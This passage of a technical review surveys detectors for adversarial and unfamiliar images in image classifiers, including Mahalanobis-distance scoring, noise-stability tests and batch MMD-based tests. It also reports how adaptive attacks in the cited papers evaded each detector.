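Lee and colleagues justify the formula by relating it to the softmax classifier. Suppose the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and shared covariance S. Multiplying out the squared distance to class c gives

φᵀS⁻¹φ − 2μ_cᵀS⁻¹φ + μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c

The term φᵀS⁻¹φ is the same for every class, so it cancels when one compares the classes' probabilities. The remaining terms give each class a score that is linear in the features, as in a softmax classifier.

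The argument shows only that Gaussian features lead to a softmax classifier, not the converse. Lee and colleagues say only that the features might be Gaussian, and support this with an experiment. Labelling CIFAR-10 images by the nearest class mean was right 94.1% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the same network's softmax output. The approximation was worse on ImageNet, where the smaller of two networks was right 63.3% of the time with the nearest class mean and 68.7% with softmax.

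Softmax confidence depends on how the classes compare with each other, so it can be close to 100% for an image whose features are far from every class. D(x) keeps the cancelled term, so it can be large for such an image.

### The input adjustment and the sum over layers

Two additions turn the formula into the full detector. The detector slightly alters each image before scoring it, moving every pixel value by a fixed amount ε in the direction that reduces the distance:

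x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓD(x))

Here ∇ₓD(x) gives the rate at which D changes with each pixel value. The adjustment helps if it moves familiar images toward the class means more than it moves unfamiliar ones.

The detector also computes a distance at several layers of the network, because earlier layers often separate familiar and unfamiliar images better than the last layer. Its score is the weighted sum Σ α_ℓD_ℓ, where D_ℓ is the distance at layer ℓ. Logistic regression fits the weights α_ℓ to examples, and a layer that does not help gets a weight near zero.

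The input adjustment and the sum over layers account for much of the detector's performance. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the detector flagged house numbers from SVHN as unfamiliar. At a false alarm rate of 5%, softmax confidence detected 32.5% of the house numbers and the distance at the last layer detected 54.5%. Adding only the input adjustment to the last-layer distance raised detection to 92.3%, adding only the sum over layers raised it to 91.5%, and adding both raised it to 96.4%.

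### Separate fits for unfamiliar images and attacks

The paper's best-known result on attacks is for Carlini-Wagner images made from CIFAR-10. According to its introduction, the detector caught 95.8% of them while accepting 95% of normal images, compared with 82.9% for local intrinsic dimensionality. In the results section, almost the same numbers, 95.8% and 82.2%, appear as AUROCs, which is probably correct since it matches the results table. The difference matters because a detector with an AUROC this high can have a much lower detection rate. In one of the paper's tests on unfamiliar images, a detector with an AUROC of 95.5% caught 75.8% of them at a 5% false alarm rate.

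Lee and colleagues fitted the layer weights and the size of the input adjustment to examples of the kind of image the detector was meant to catch. For unfamiliar images, they used 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 from the unfamiliar collection they later tested. For attacks, they used a tenth of the test images in normal, noisy and attacked versions. Their published code, *deep Mahalanobis detector*, has separate regression scripts for the two tasks. Both tasks use the same formula, class means and covariance, but each has its own fitted detector, so a high score on house numbers does not show that the same detector would catch a Carlini-Wagner attack.

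They did test how well weights carry over from one task to another, and the results varied. On CIFAR-10, the detector fitted on FGSM images had an AUROC of 93.9% for Carlini-Wagner images and 78.1% for DeepFool images, compared with 95.8% and 91.6% when the weights were fitted to each attack. Fitting on FGSM images also lowered the share of house numbers caught as unfamiliar from 96.4% to 75.8%, and from 91.9% to 41.9% with a network trained on CIFAR-100.

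Chen and colleagues tried the reverse, fitting the weights on familiar and outlier images and then testing on attacked ones. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector flagged 7.1% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and 4.3% of attacked CIFAR-100 images. The change of weights may have contributed to these low rates, but so may the small size of the attacks, which altered each colour value by at most one of its 255 steps.

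Lee and colleagues used noisy images in fitting the detector. They say they followed the strategy of Feinman and colleagues, whose code, *detecting adversarial samples*, treats matched noise as harmless, but they do not state how large their own noise was. They report AUROCs for normal images against attacked ones, with no separate figure for noisy images. Their results therefore do not show how well the detector distinguishes an attack from a random change of the same size.

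### Should an attacked image raise an alarm?

Lee and colleagues count an alarm on an attacked image as a success, whereas Chen and colleagues count it as a mistake if the change is too small to alter what the picture shows. They worry that a car could fail to stop because its detector rejects a slightly altered stop sign. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also treats such alarms as unnecessary, and trains its network on attacked images so that the detector can distinguish them from unfamiliar ones.

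An alarm on the altered stop sign can prevent an accident if the classifier labels the sign as a speed limit, but it discards a correct answer if the classifier still labels the sign correctly. Chen and colleagues' definition treats the alarm as wrong in both cases. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the Carlini-Wagner attack had reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, so alarms on those images would not have discarded any correct answers.

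Chen and colleagues also cite the low detection rates for such images as evidence that the images are familiar. But these rates show only that the images look normal in the statistics the detectors compute. By the same reasoning, images with larger attacks that the Mahalanobis distance does flag would count as unfamiliar, even though they still show the same objects.

Lorenz and colleagues agree that an attacked image is an altered version of familiar data, but add that the classifier bases its decision on different parts of the picture. They checked this with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that most influence a label. The maps often changed under attack. Under DeepFool, however, they stayed very similar for many images even though the attack almost always succeeded, so a shift in the heat map can't define an attacked image.

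A defender can avoid the dispute over words by stating what an alarm is for. Detecting successful attacks is useful for stopping wrong answers, whatever the attacks are called, but if the alarm is meant to find new kinds of object, then alarms on attacked images of cats are errors.

### Sixteen detectors and four attacks

Lorenz and colleagues tested sixteen detectors, and only two showed even a partial ability to detect attacks. Both use the Mahalanobis distance. One is Lee and colleagues' method. The other, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts an image's distance to the centre of the whole training set.

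The table gives AUROCs for a network trained on ImageNet. Projected gradient descent and FGSM changed each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. The masked attack changed only a square of 60 × 60 pixels, but could change those pixels by any amount.

| Detector | Projected gradient descent | Masked version | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.95% | 90.0% | 52.9% | 49.2% |
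| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.2% | 51.0% | 73.3% | 65.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.7% | 48.4% | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Softmax confidence | 4.1% | 22.2% | 70.5% | 60.8% |

The Mahalanobis distance identified images attacked with projected gradient descent almost perfectly, while twelve of the fourteen other detectors had AUROCs of about 5% or less. The attack raises the wrong class's score so far that most detectors rate the attacked images as more normal than clean ones. But the Mahalanobis distance did no better than guessing against FGSM and DeepFool, which also fooled the network at least 93% of the time.

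The likely reason is again how far each attack moves the features. Projected gradient descent probably carries them past the wrong class's training examples, while DeepFool and FGSM stop sooner. If this is right, an attacker could avoid the detector by stopping early, even without knowing it exists. Lee and colleagues got a better result for DeepFool on CIFAR-10 by using weights fitted to that attack, but a defender would not normally have such weights.

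### Confident labels for unrecognisable pictures

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, used the same Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 to find both attacked and unfamiliar images, measuring distance in the network's last hidden layer. He set the threshold for 5% false alarms on clean images not used to fit the detector. It flagged 98% of images attacked by projected gradient descent and 70% of unfamiliar images from SVHN, while softmax confidence flagged 0% and 53%, respectively. One fitted detector can therefore respond to both kinds of image, and this one caught attacks more reliably even though it was meant to find unfamiliar images.

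Borji mainly studies image changes of at least a chosen size that leave the network's original label in place, with close to 100% confidence. An ordinary attack instead makes a small change that gives the picture a wrong label. Borji's largest changes turned the pictures into coloured noise. Five people identified 85% of the clean images but only 8% of the most heavily altered ones, while the network kept the original label for all of them. The label is wrong only in the sense that the picture no longer shows the object.

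Neither softmax confidence nor the energy score flagged any of these images, as one would expect, because the optimisation keeps the network confident. The Mahalanobis detector flagged 100% at every size tested, including the smallest, at which people still recognised 88% of the images. Its detections therefore did not depend on whether a person could recognise the image.

A detector that uses the cosine of the angle between feature vectors flagged 0% of the altered images, because their features pointed in nearly the same direction as those of training images. Small deviations in low-variance directions would explain both results, since they barely change the angle but greatly increase the Mahalanobis distance.

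The Mahalanobis detector did much worse on a small vision transformer that Borji trained from scratch. A vision transformer is a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The detector flagged 1% of the images altered to attack this network at the smallest alteration size and 50% at the largest. The 100% rate therefore depends on the network, and a defender would have to measure the rate again after changing the classifier.

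### Attacks aimed at the distance

Lee and colleagues ran one test in which the attacker knew the detector. They generated images with a small Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class. These images looked like random noise and fooled the classifier. Their detector separated them from normal images better than the other methods did, and they concluded that it was robust. But the test did not cover the more usual attack, in which someone slightly alters a particular picture.

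Chen and colleagues started from ordinary pictures, changing familiar images to look unfamiliar to the detector and unfamiliar images to look familiar. Changes of just one step per colour value lowered the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.5% to 32.5%. The attack succeeded without accounting for the input adjustment that Lee and colleagues had found very useful against their noise-like images.

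Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, allowed changes of up to 8 steps and averaged the results over eight unfamiliar collections. A vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance had the best AUROC of the methods they tested on clean CIFAR-10 images, at 99.5%. Its AUROC dropped to 13.6% when they attacked only the familiar images and to 49.5% when they attacked only the unfamiliar ones. When they attacked both, it dropped to 0.0%, meaning that every familiar image scored as more anomalous than practically every unfamiliar one. An attacker can push the distance in either direction, to hide an unfamiliar image or to cause false alarms on harmless ones.

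The experiments also show why testing a detector only with attacks on the classifier is not enough. For one defended network, the detector's AUROC was 81.3% under an attack on the classifier but 54.4% under an attack on the detector. The classifier still labelled 77.7% of images correctly under the detector attack, compared with 41.9% under the classifier attack. These tests did not require the attacker to fool the classifier and detector at once.

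In his detector-aware test, Borji tried to keep the original label on a heavily altered image while reducing its Mahalanobis distance. Detection fell from 100% to 0%, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time with changes as large as before. A second detector, fitted on separate data, also flagged 0%, so the attacker needed to know only the type of detector, not its exact means and covariance. On the vision transformer, detection fell from 43% to 0%.

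Combining layers did not help against an attacker who took them into account. When the attack targeted only the last hidden layer, a detector on an earlier layer still flagged 22% of images, but when Borji targeted both layers, both detectors flagged 0%. A variant with a separate covariance matrix for each class initially flagged every image, which Borji traced to a threshold set on the same images used to fit the detector. It also flagged 77% of new clean images, and once he corrected the threshold, the attack evaded this variant too.

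### Detection rates for matched noise

Borji tested whether his altered images became unrecognisable just because so much had changed. As a control for each one, he added random noise to the original picture, scaled to the same L2 norm as the optimised change. At the largest size of change, a separate network recognised 48.5% of the optimised images and 14.5% of the noisy ones, so on CIFAR-10 the optimised changes preserved more of the picture than random noise did.

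Neither the paper nor its appendices report how often the Mahalanobis detector flagged the noisy images, so it is unclear whether it responded to the optimisation or to any change of that size. At the largest size, a high rate on noise would not be surprising, because the noise also destroys the picture. The smallest size, an L2 norm of 1, would be more informative, since a change of that size is only about five of 255 steps if spread evenly over the image. If the detector flagged few noisy images at that size, its 100% rate on the optimised ones would be good evidence of an attack-specific signal, but if it flagged nearly all of them, it would be responding to disturbance in general.

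The 98% rate on ordinary attacks does not answer the same question, and neither do Lorenz and colleagues' AUROCs, which compare attacked images only with clean ones. False alarms from harmless changes are also a practical concern. On medical scans, *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that the Mahalanobis distance detected typical attacks well but raised more false alarms than its own method. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tried the distance because, in another detector, JPEG compression had produced the same warning signal as attacks.

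## Adding noise to an input to see whether its label is stable

Feinman and colleagues used random noise as a control, to check that a detector was responding to more than just a disturbed input. Other detectors add noise to the input as part of the test and measure how the classifier's output changes, much as dropout uncertainty measures the effect of switching off hidden units. The output often changes more for attacked images than for clean ones. But attackers who allow for the test can make images whose outputs change no more than those of clean images, and the outputs for some harmless images also change a lot.

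### Why noise might dislodge an attacked image

If a linear classifier's weights have length 1, noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel moves its score by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The noise therefore changes the label of an image at distance m from the decision boundary with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. With σ = 0.1, an image at distance 0.05 changes its label in 31% of noisy copies, and an image at distance 0.5 does so in about 3 in ten million.

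This calculation is the same whether or not the image was attacked. If the boundary is flat, a natural image and an attacked one at the same distance from it are equally unstable, so the test measures only closeness to the boundary.

Adding noise can single out attacked images only if the decision boundary is curved. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.1 moves an image a distance of about 5.5, almost entirely perpendicular to the attacker's direction. If the wrong class occupies only a narrow region around the attacked image, the noise moves the image out of that region, usually back into its true class. A natural image typically has a wide region of its own class around it, so the same noise doesn't change its label. A noisy image should keep its label too, because adding noise twice is the same as adding slightly stronger noise once. For example, noise with standard deviations of 0.03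 and 0.04 combines into noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, found pockets of this kind on CIFAR-10. They averaged a network's predictions over planes that contained the natural image, the attacked image and a random sideways direction. The attacked images lay in a cone with the true class on either side. The attacked images were about thirteen times closer to their originals than to any other image in the dataset, which helps explain why noise favours the original class over other classes.

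### Recording how the gaps between class scores move

Roth and colleagues built a test that can detect an attack even if the label never changes. Let f_z(x) be the logit of class z, and let y be the class the network predicts. The gap between a rival class and the predicted one, f_z(x) − f_y(x), is negative because y has the highest logit. The test adds noise η and records how far the gap moves:

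g_z(x, η) = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)]

A positive value means the rival has gained on the predicted class. Small gains are normal, since noise tends to make a classifier less certain, and some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others. For each rival, the test therefore subtracts the average value for clean training images of class y and divides by the standard deviation. It then averages the result over 256 noisy copies and flags the image if the average reaches the threshold for any rival. The test's estimate of the true class is the rival that exceeds its threshold by the most. The full version repeats this with several types and strengths of noise and takes a majority vote.

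The table gives invented numbers for two images. The network labels both "dog", and the only other possible label is "cat". Among clean images labelled "dog", the gap changes by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The threshold is 2.

| | Attacked picture of a cat | Real dog that resembles a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Gap without noise | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Gaps in four noisy copies | −1.2, −0.6, −1.0, −0.8 | −1.1, 0.2, −0.9, 0.2 |
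| Average gap with noise | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Movement | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Standardised movement | 3.0 | −0.3 |

The attacked cat keeps its wrong label in all four copies, but the test flags it because the gap moves steadily towards "cat". The real dog changes its label in two copies and still passes, because its gap moves in both directions and the movements nearly cancel. In a linear classifier, the movements would cancel on average for every image, whatever its distance from the boundary. So in principle the test can distinguish an attacked image from a natural one near the boundary.

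### Detection rates and natural images near a boundary

Depending on the network, the test detected 93.8% to 99.1% of CIFAR-10 images attacked with projected gradient descent, with changes of up to 8 of 255 steps, and flagged 0.2% to 1.4% of clean images. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 2 steps, it detected at least 99.6% of attacked images on all five networks and flagged at most 1.9% of clean ones. It also detected 91.6% of Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 and flagged 4.8% of clean images.

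Roth and colleagues checked whether the attacked images were simply closer to a boundary than natural ones. The average distance to the nearest boundary was 0.37 for attacked images and 0.27 for natural ones, so closeness can't explain the results for this attack. The results for their weakest network also suggest this. It labelled only 73.5% of clean images correctly, so many of them were probably near a boundary, yet the test flagged just 1.4% of clean images. Even so, when the false-alarm rate is 1%, almost all the false alarms could be borderline images, and the paper doesn't report how many were. It shows that attacks move a network's features much further than noise of about the same size, but not how often the test flags images with only noise added.

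*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* describes a simple test for medical-scan classifiers that output a single probability p of disease. The test adds a little noise to a scan and flags it as an attack if p changes by more than twice the standard deviation of the changes seen on clean scans. On average it caught 94.8% of attacks, with 3.0% false alarms. It is more likely to flag a clean scan by mistake when the classifier is undecided. The network computes p with the sigmoid function, whose slope is p(1 − p), or 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the same small change in the sigmoid's input changes an undecided prediction about 25 times as much as a confident one. The false-alarm rates fit this explanation, although other differences between the scans may contribute. They were about 2% on brain scans, where the networks were 99% accurate,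 and between 2.3% and 4.4% on chest and eye images, where accuracy was 89% to 94%.

*NCCR* (2025) attributes the instability of attacked images to their closeness to a decision boundary, but reports that natural images vary widely in how easily their labels change. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) found a similar instability by covering parts of each picture instead of adding noise. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* found that JPEG compression, a harmless form of processing, can also make labels unstable.

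The signal can reverse. In *FPT-Noise*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) describe earlier work on CLIP in which small noise moved the features of attacked images less than those of clean ones. They found that raising the noise from 4 steps to 32 increased the response of attacked images more than that of clean ones. As with dropout uncertainty, a defender has to know whether a high or a low value indicates an attack.

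### Attacked images that stay stable

Roth and colleagues also tried an attack designed to keep working when noise is added. Their test still caught 71.4% to 81.3% of the attack's images, with false-alarm rates of 2.8% to 4.5%, and they concluded that an informed attacker could not evade it. Two re-tests showed that this attack was too weak.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, reproduced the high detection rates for a standard attack on CIFAR-10. They then made adversarial images whose class scores resembled those of ordinary images both with and without noise. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test caught at most 2.2% of them, fewer than the 5% that flagging images at random would catch.

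Hosseini and colleagues also replaced the fixed thresholds with a small neural network trained to recognise attacked images from the same scores. After training on the new attack, it caught 62.7% of such images, but only 1.7% once the attacker took the retrained detector into account. Twenty-five rounds of retraining raised the latter rate to only 2.9%. They concluded that instability under noise is not a fundamental property of adversarial images.

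*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains why the test had worked on standard attacks. A gap's movement is the predicted class's lead before noise minus its average lead under noise. An image can therefore set off the test if its lead starts unusually large or if little of its lead remains under noise. Projected gradient descent tends to produce abnormally large leads, which would explain how the test caught images that were no closer to a boundary than natural ones. The Carlini-Wagner attack tends to stop very close to a boundary, where noise often changes the label.

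An attack can succeed without giving an image an unusual lead or making its label unstable. Tramèr and colleagues first produced images with ordinary leads, and the test caught 17% of them using one source of noise and 10% using ten. When they also made the images as stable as ordinary ones, the test caught none, and the classifier mislabelled every image. The instability therefore comes from where standard attacks leave an image. Tramèr and colleagues did not establish how well the noise test would work on a network trained on attacks, where it is hard to make one image imitate the scores of another.

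### Requiring an image to be stable and close to a boundary

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, accept that an informed attacker can pass a noise test by pushing an image deep into the wrong class. Natural images usually keep their label under random noise, but an optimised change can alter it within a few steps. To catch the attacker's images, they require an image to show both properties.

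The detector measures how much the class probabilities change when noise is added to an image. It also runs its own attack on the image and counts the steps needed to reach a chosen class and the steps needed to reach any class other than the predicted one. It flags the image if any of the three measurements is too high.

An attacker then faces a trade-off. An image just across the boundary can be moved out of the wrong class in few steps, but it is likely to fail the noise test. Moving it deeper into that class makes its label more stable but increases the number of steps needed to leave. Yu and colleagues observed this trade-off on ImageNet, with each measurement's threshold set to give 20% false alarms. In one version of their attack, the noise test caught 6.6% of images, while the count of steps to a chosen class caught 72.4%. In another, the noise test caught 58.5% and the step count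 caught 20.5%.

In the worst case on ImageNet, all three measurements combined detected 49% of attacks with a 20% false alarm rate, and 26.4% with a 10% rate. The attacker could change each colour value by up to a tenth of its range, which often left visible distortion. These detection rates are about two and a half times what random flagging would achieve, but a detector that rejects a fifth of harmless images and misses about half of the attacks would be hard to use. Checking an unaltered image also took about five seconds.

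Yu and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the wide variation among natural images. A borderline image is likely to fail the noise test, and the detector then rejects it despite its closeness to the boundary, because an image has to pass on all three measurements. An image that the classifier labels with great confidence can instead fail because it needs too many steps to reach a boundary. On CIFAR-10, where the network tolerated only a tenth as much noise and natural images lay further from a boundary, the worst detection rate was 18.7% at a 10% false-alarm rate. Yu and colleagues advise against using the detector where its assumptions fail in this way.

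An image can meet both conditions, as natural images of the wrong class usually do. Tramèr and colleagues found attacked images that also met both. Within the original limits on the size of the change, they reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images. They also noticed that the detector counted steps with a non-standard version of projected gradient descent. They thought the standard version would probably have worked better, but left that question open.

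### Scoring noisy copies of unfamiliar images

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, use noise to protect an OOD detector from attack. Their method, ROSS, is meant to find unfamiliar images, and the attacks in their experiments target the detector's score and not the classifier's label. ROSS makes 25 noisy copies of an image and computes an existing score, such as softmax confidence, for each. It takes the median m of these scores and their median absolute deviation s, which is the typical distance of a score from the median. The final score is

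S(x) = min(c, m) + max(0, m − c) · (1 + λ/s)

Here a high score means that an image looks familiar. The cut-off c is a value that 95% of held-out familiar images exceed, and λ, usually 0.05, sets the size of the bonus for stability. In an invented example with c = 0.6 and m = 0.8, a stable image with s = 0.01 gets a final score of 1.8, and an unstable one with s = 0.1 gets 0.9. An image with m = 0.5 gets 0.5 however stable it is, because the bonus applies only above the cut-off. The formula implies that the bonus doesn't affect which images the detector flags if the threshold is at or below c, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 5% or less.

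The median accounts for most of ROSS's performance. With GEN, a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities, the median alone had an average AUROC of 83.7% on unattacked CIFAR-10 tests, compared with 84.7% for ROSS. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet the two were nearly equal. Instability is an unreliable sign even of unfamiliarity. Alone, it had an AUROC of 70.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet, where the familiar images tended to be less stable than the unfamiliar ones.

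ROSS did much better under attack than the scores it was built on. When Stoica and colleagues changed unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images by up to 8 steps to make them look familiar, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 3.8%, and ROSS raised it to 52.7%, which is still close to guessing. On CIFAR-100, the best version of ROSS reached only 44.7% under the same attack. Stoica and colleagues do not report results for the median alone under attack, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the instability term.

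Stronger noise gives more protection up to a point, but makes unfamiliar images harder to detect when there is no attack. The table shows the AUROC of ROSS with the GEN score on CIFAR-10, under attacks that make unfamiliar images look familiar. Noise levels are standard deviations.

| Noise level | No attack | Changes of up to 4 steps | Changes of up to 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 55.7% | 18.9% |
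| 0.05 | 89.6% | 66.7% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 71.6% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.2% | 50.5% |

At the recommended noise level of 0.1, the detector's AUROC without an attack is 6.4 points lower than at the weakest level. This doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy, because the classifier can still label the original image. The extra running time is small because a graphics processor can handle the 25 copies together. In one test, the time per image rose from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

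Most of these attacks targeted the underlying score and not ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS directly, averaging over five noisy copies and allowing changes of up to 4 steps. This attack was weaker than the ordinary one, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. But Roth and colleagues' test had also withstood an attack that averaged over noise, and then failed once attackers chose a better objective.

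## Testing a batch of inputs instead of one

The detectors described so far score one input at a time. A defender can also collect recent inputs into a batch and test whether the batch as a whole differs from clean data. A change too small to detect in one image may be detectable when many images share it. However, an alarm doesn't show which inputs in the batch caused it.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and the permutation test

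A two-sample test compares a reference set of clean inputs with a new batch. Its null hypothesis is that both come from the same distribution, and it flags the batch if the observed difference would be unlikely under that hypothesis. Most batch tests for attacks measure the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent clean inputs, y and y′ are independent inputs from the batch's distribution, and E denotes an average. The kernel k measures similarity. It is usually the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth b, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/b²), which equals 1 for identical inputs. Feinman and colleagues' density detector sums the same function.

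Suppose pairs of clean images have an average similarity of 0.6, pairs within the batch 0.4, and mixed pairs 0.45. Then MMD² is 0.6 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.1. If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and MMD² is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² is zero only if the distributions are the same, so given enough inputs the test can detect any difference between them.

MMD² varies by chance when it is computed from a limited number of inputs, so a permutation test determines how large a value must be to be surprising. The test pools the clean inputs and the batch, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes MMD². With 99 shuffles, it flags the batch if at most four of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original. If all the inputs come from one distribution, the original value is equally likely to have any rank among the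 100 values, so the probability of falsely flagging a batch is at most 5%. This guarantee also requires the inputs to be independent of each other.

### The first batch tests needed 10 to 100 inputs

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) applied MMD with a Gaussian kernel directly to the inputs of several classifiers. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size if all 200 runs of the test flagged it. On MNIST digits, confident detection took 10 inputs for an attack on a linear classifier, 50 for FGSM and 100 for JSMA. Even with 500 inputs, the test did not confidently detect an attack on decision trees that changed one pixel on average. On Android malware and medical data, 10 to 50 inputs were enough.

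Some of these attacks were easy to detect. On the images, FGSM changed each pixel by 0.275, or about 70 of 255 steps. On the malware data, where every feature is 0 or 1, FGSM produces fractions, which Grosse and colleagues acknowledge makes the attack straightforward to detect.

They also measured MMD for digits altered without any attack. In samples of 1,000, MMD was 0.105 for ordinary test digits and 0.603 for the FGSM digits, the highest value for any attack. Blurred digits reached 1.021 and subsampled ones 2.159. The blurring and subsampling weren't matched in size to the attacks, but an MMD threshold that flagged the attacks would also have flagged these digits.

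When Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own attack, it failed on CIFAR-10 even with all 10,000 test images in the batch.

### Measuring similarity by the classifier's features

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced this failure on CIFAR-10. They concluded that attacked and natural images do come from different distributions, and that earlier tests had missed the difference because of how they used MMD.

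One problem was that the Gaussian kernel compared raw pixels and gave every pixel equal weight. Gao and colleagues instead compared features from near the end of the classifier, where attacked images differ more clearly from natural ones. Their kernel is

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε)s(x, y) + ε] · q(x, y)

where s is a Gaussian kernel on the features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the images themselves, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The q term ensures that the discrepancy is zero only when the distributions are identical.

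Researchers had also neglected the choice of bandwidth in earlier tests. If the bandwidth is very small, every pair of different images has a similarity near 0, and if it is very large, near 1. In both cases the three averages in the formula are nearly equal and the test detects little. Gao and colleagues used one part of the data to choose the ε and two bandwidths that maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, then ran the test on the rest.

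Gao and colleagues also addressed dependence between inputs. An attacker may make several versions of one image, and a permutation test, which sets its threshold by shuffling inputs, then gives the wrong threshold. They replaced it with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by random weights that are similar for neighbouring inputs. This preserves some of the dependence that shuffling destroys. Inputs in harmless batches, such as successive frames of a video, can also be dependent.

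The resulting test, SAMMD, detected more attacks than the other two-sample tests Gao and colleagues tried. They also tried MMD on local intrinsic dimensionality and on features based on the Mahalanobis distance, but both versions flagged far more than 5% of clean batches. They attribute this to the features' sensitivity to any perturbation.

### Noise and attacks at equal batch sizes

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested both random noise and FGSM attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images in a batch and repeated each test on five random splits of the data.

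The table compares the paper's two best methods. One tests each of the classifier's ten class probabilities and flags the batch if any differs significantly at the 0.5% level, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate to about 5%. The other applies MMD to features from an untrained network. The detection rates appear to be averages over the three proportions of altered images, so noise and attacks are compared at the same batch sizes and the same mix of proportions.

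| Change | Class probabilities, 100 images | Class probabilities, 1,000 images | MMD, 100 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 3% | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| Medium noise | 13% | 23% | 3% | 30% |
| FGSM attack | 43% | 83% | 27% | 40% |
| Medium rotation, shift and zoom | 67% | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| Large noise | 63% | 87% | 70% | 100% |

Both methods detected the attack more often than medium noise and less often than large noise or a moderate rotation, shift and zoom. A high detection rate therefore doesn't indicate an attack. The noise wasn't matched to the attack in size, so the experiment can't show whether either method detects an attack more often than noise of the same size.

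Detection also improved when more of the images were altered. With batches of 100, the class-probability method detected 25% of cases when a tenth of the images were altered and 64% when all of them were, averaged over all the kinds of change.

The tests even found a difference between MNIST's original training and test images, which most researchers treat as samples from one distribution. The handwritten sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

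### Feature spread and local covariance

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *USAD* that MMD needs large batches because it mainly captures shifts in the average position of the features, while attacks also change their spread and their response to noise. MMD can in principle detect any difference, so their argument concerns what it can detect from a small batch. They propose a separate statistic for each effect.

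Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how widely the features spread in the batch and in the clean set. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread V of a set of images is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of them, and VD is the squared difference between the two values of V. In the example above, the clean images have a spread of 0.4 and the batch 0.6, so VD is 0.04. VD does not use the similarity of mixed pairs, so a batch whose features have moved without spreading out or bunching together can have a large MMD but a VD of zero.

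Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) builds on the idea that attacked images are unstable under noise. The defender makes 200 noisy copies of each image, using noise with a standard deviation of one pixel step, and computes the features f of each copy. The covariance matrix for image x is

Σₓ = (1/199) Σ (f(x + δᵢ) − f̄)(f(x + δᵢ) − f̄)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the 200 noise samples δᵢ, and f̄ is the average of the copies' features. PCD is the MMD² between the clean images' matrices and the batch's matrices.

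The full test, USAD, combines VD and PCD into the statistic tᵀC⁻¹t, where t is the vector of the two values and C is their covariance matrix across clean batches. This statistic resembles the Mahalanobis distance, and a permutation test sets the threshold.

The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 for projected gradient descent with changes of up to 4 steps, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Every image in these batches is attacked. In each of the last three rows, the attacker knows the named test and optimises against it.

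| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 83.2% |
| PCD | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
| VD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PCD, informed attacker | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| VD, informed attacker | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| USAD, informed attacker | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

VD accounts for USAD's perfect score against the standard attack, but it is the easier statistic to evade. Smaller changes are also harder to detect. With changes of one step and batches of 50, USAD detected 66.3% of batches attacked by projected gradient descent and 29.8% of those attacked by AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks.

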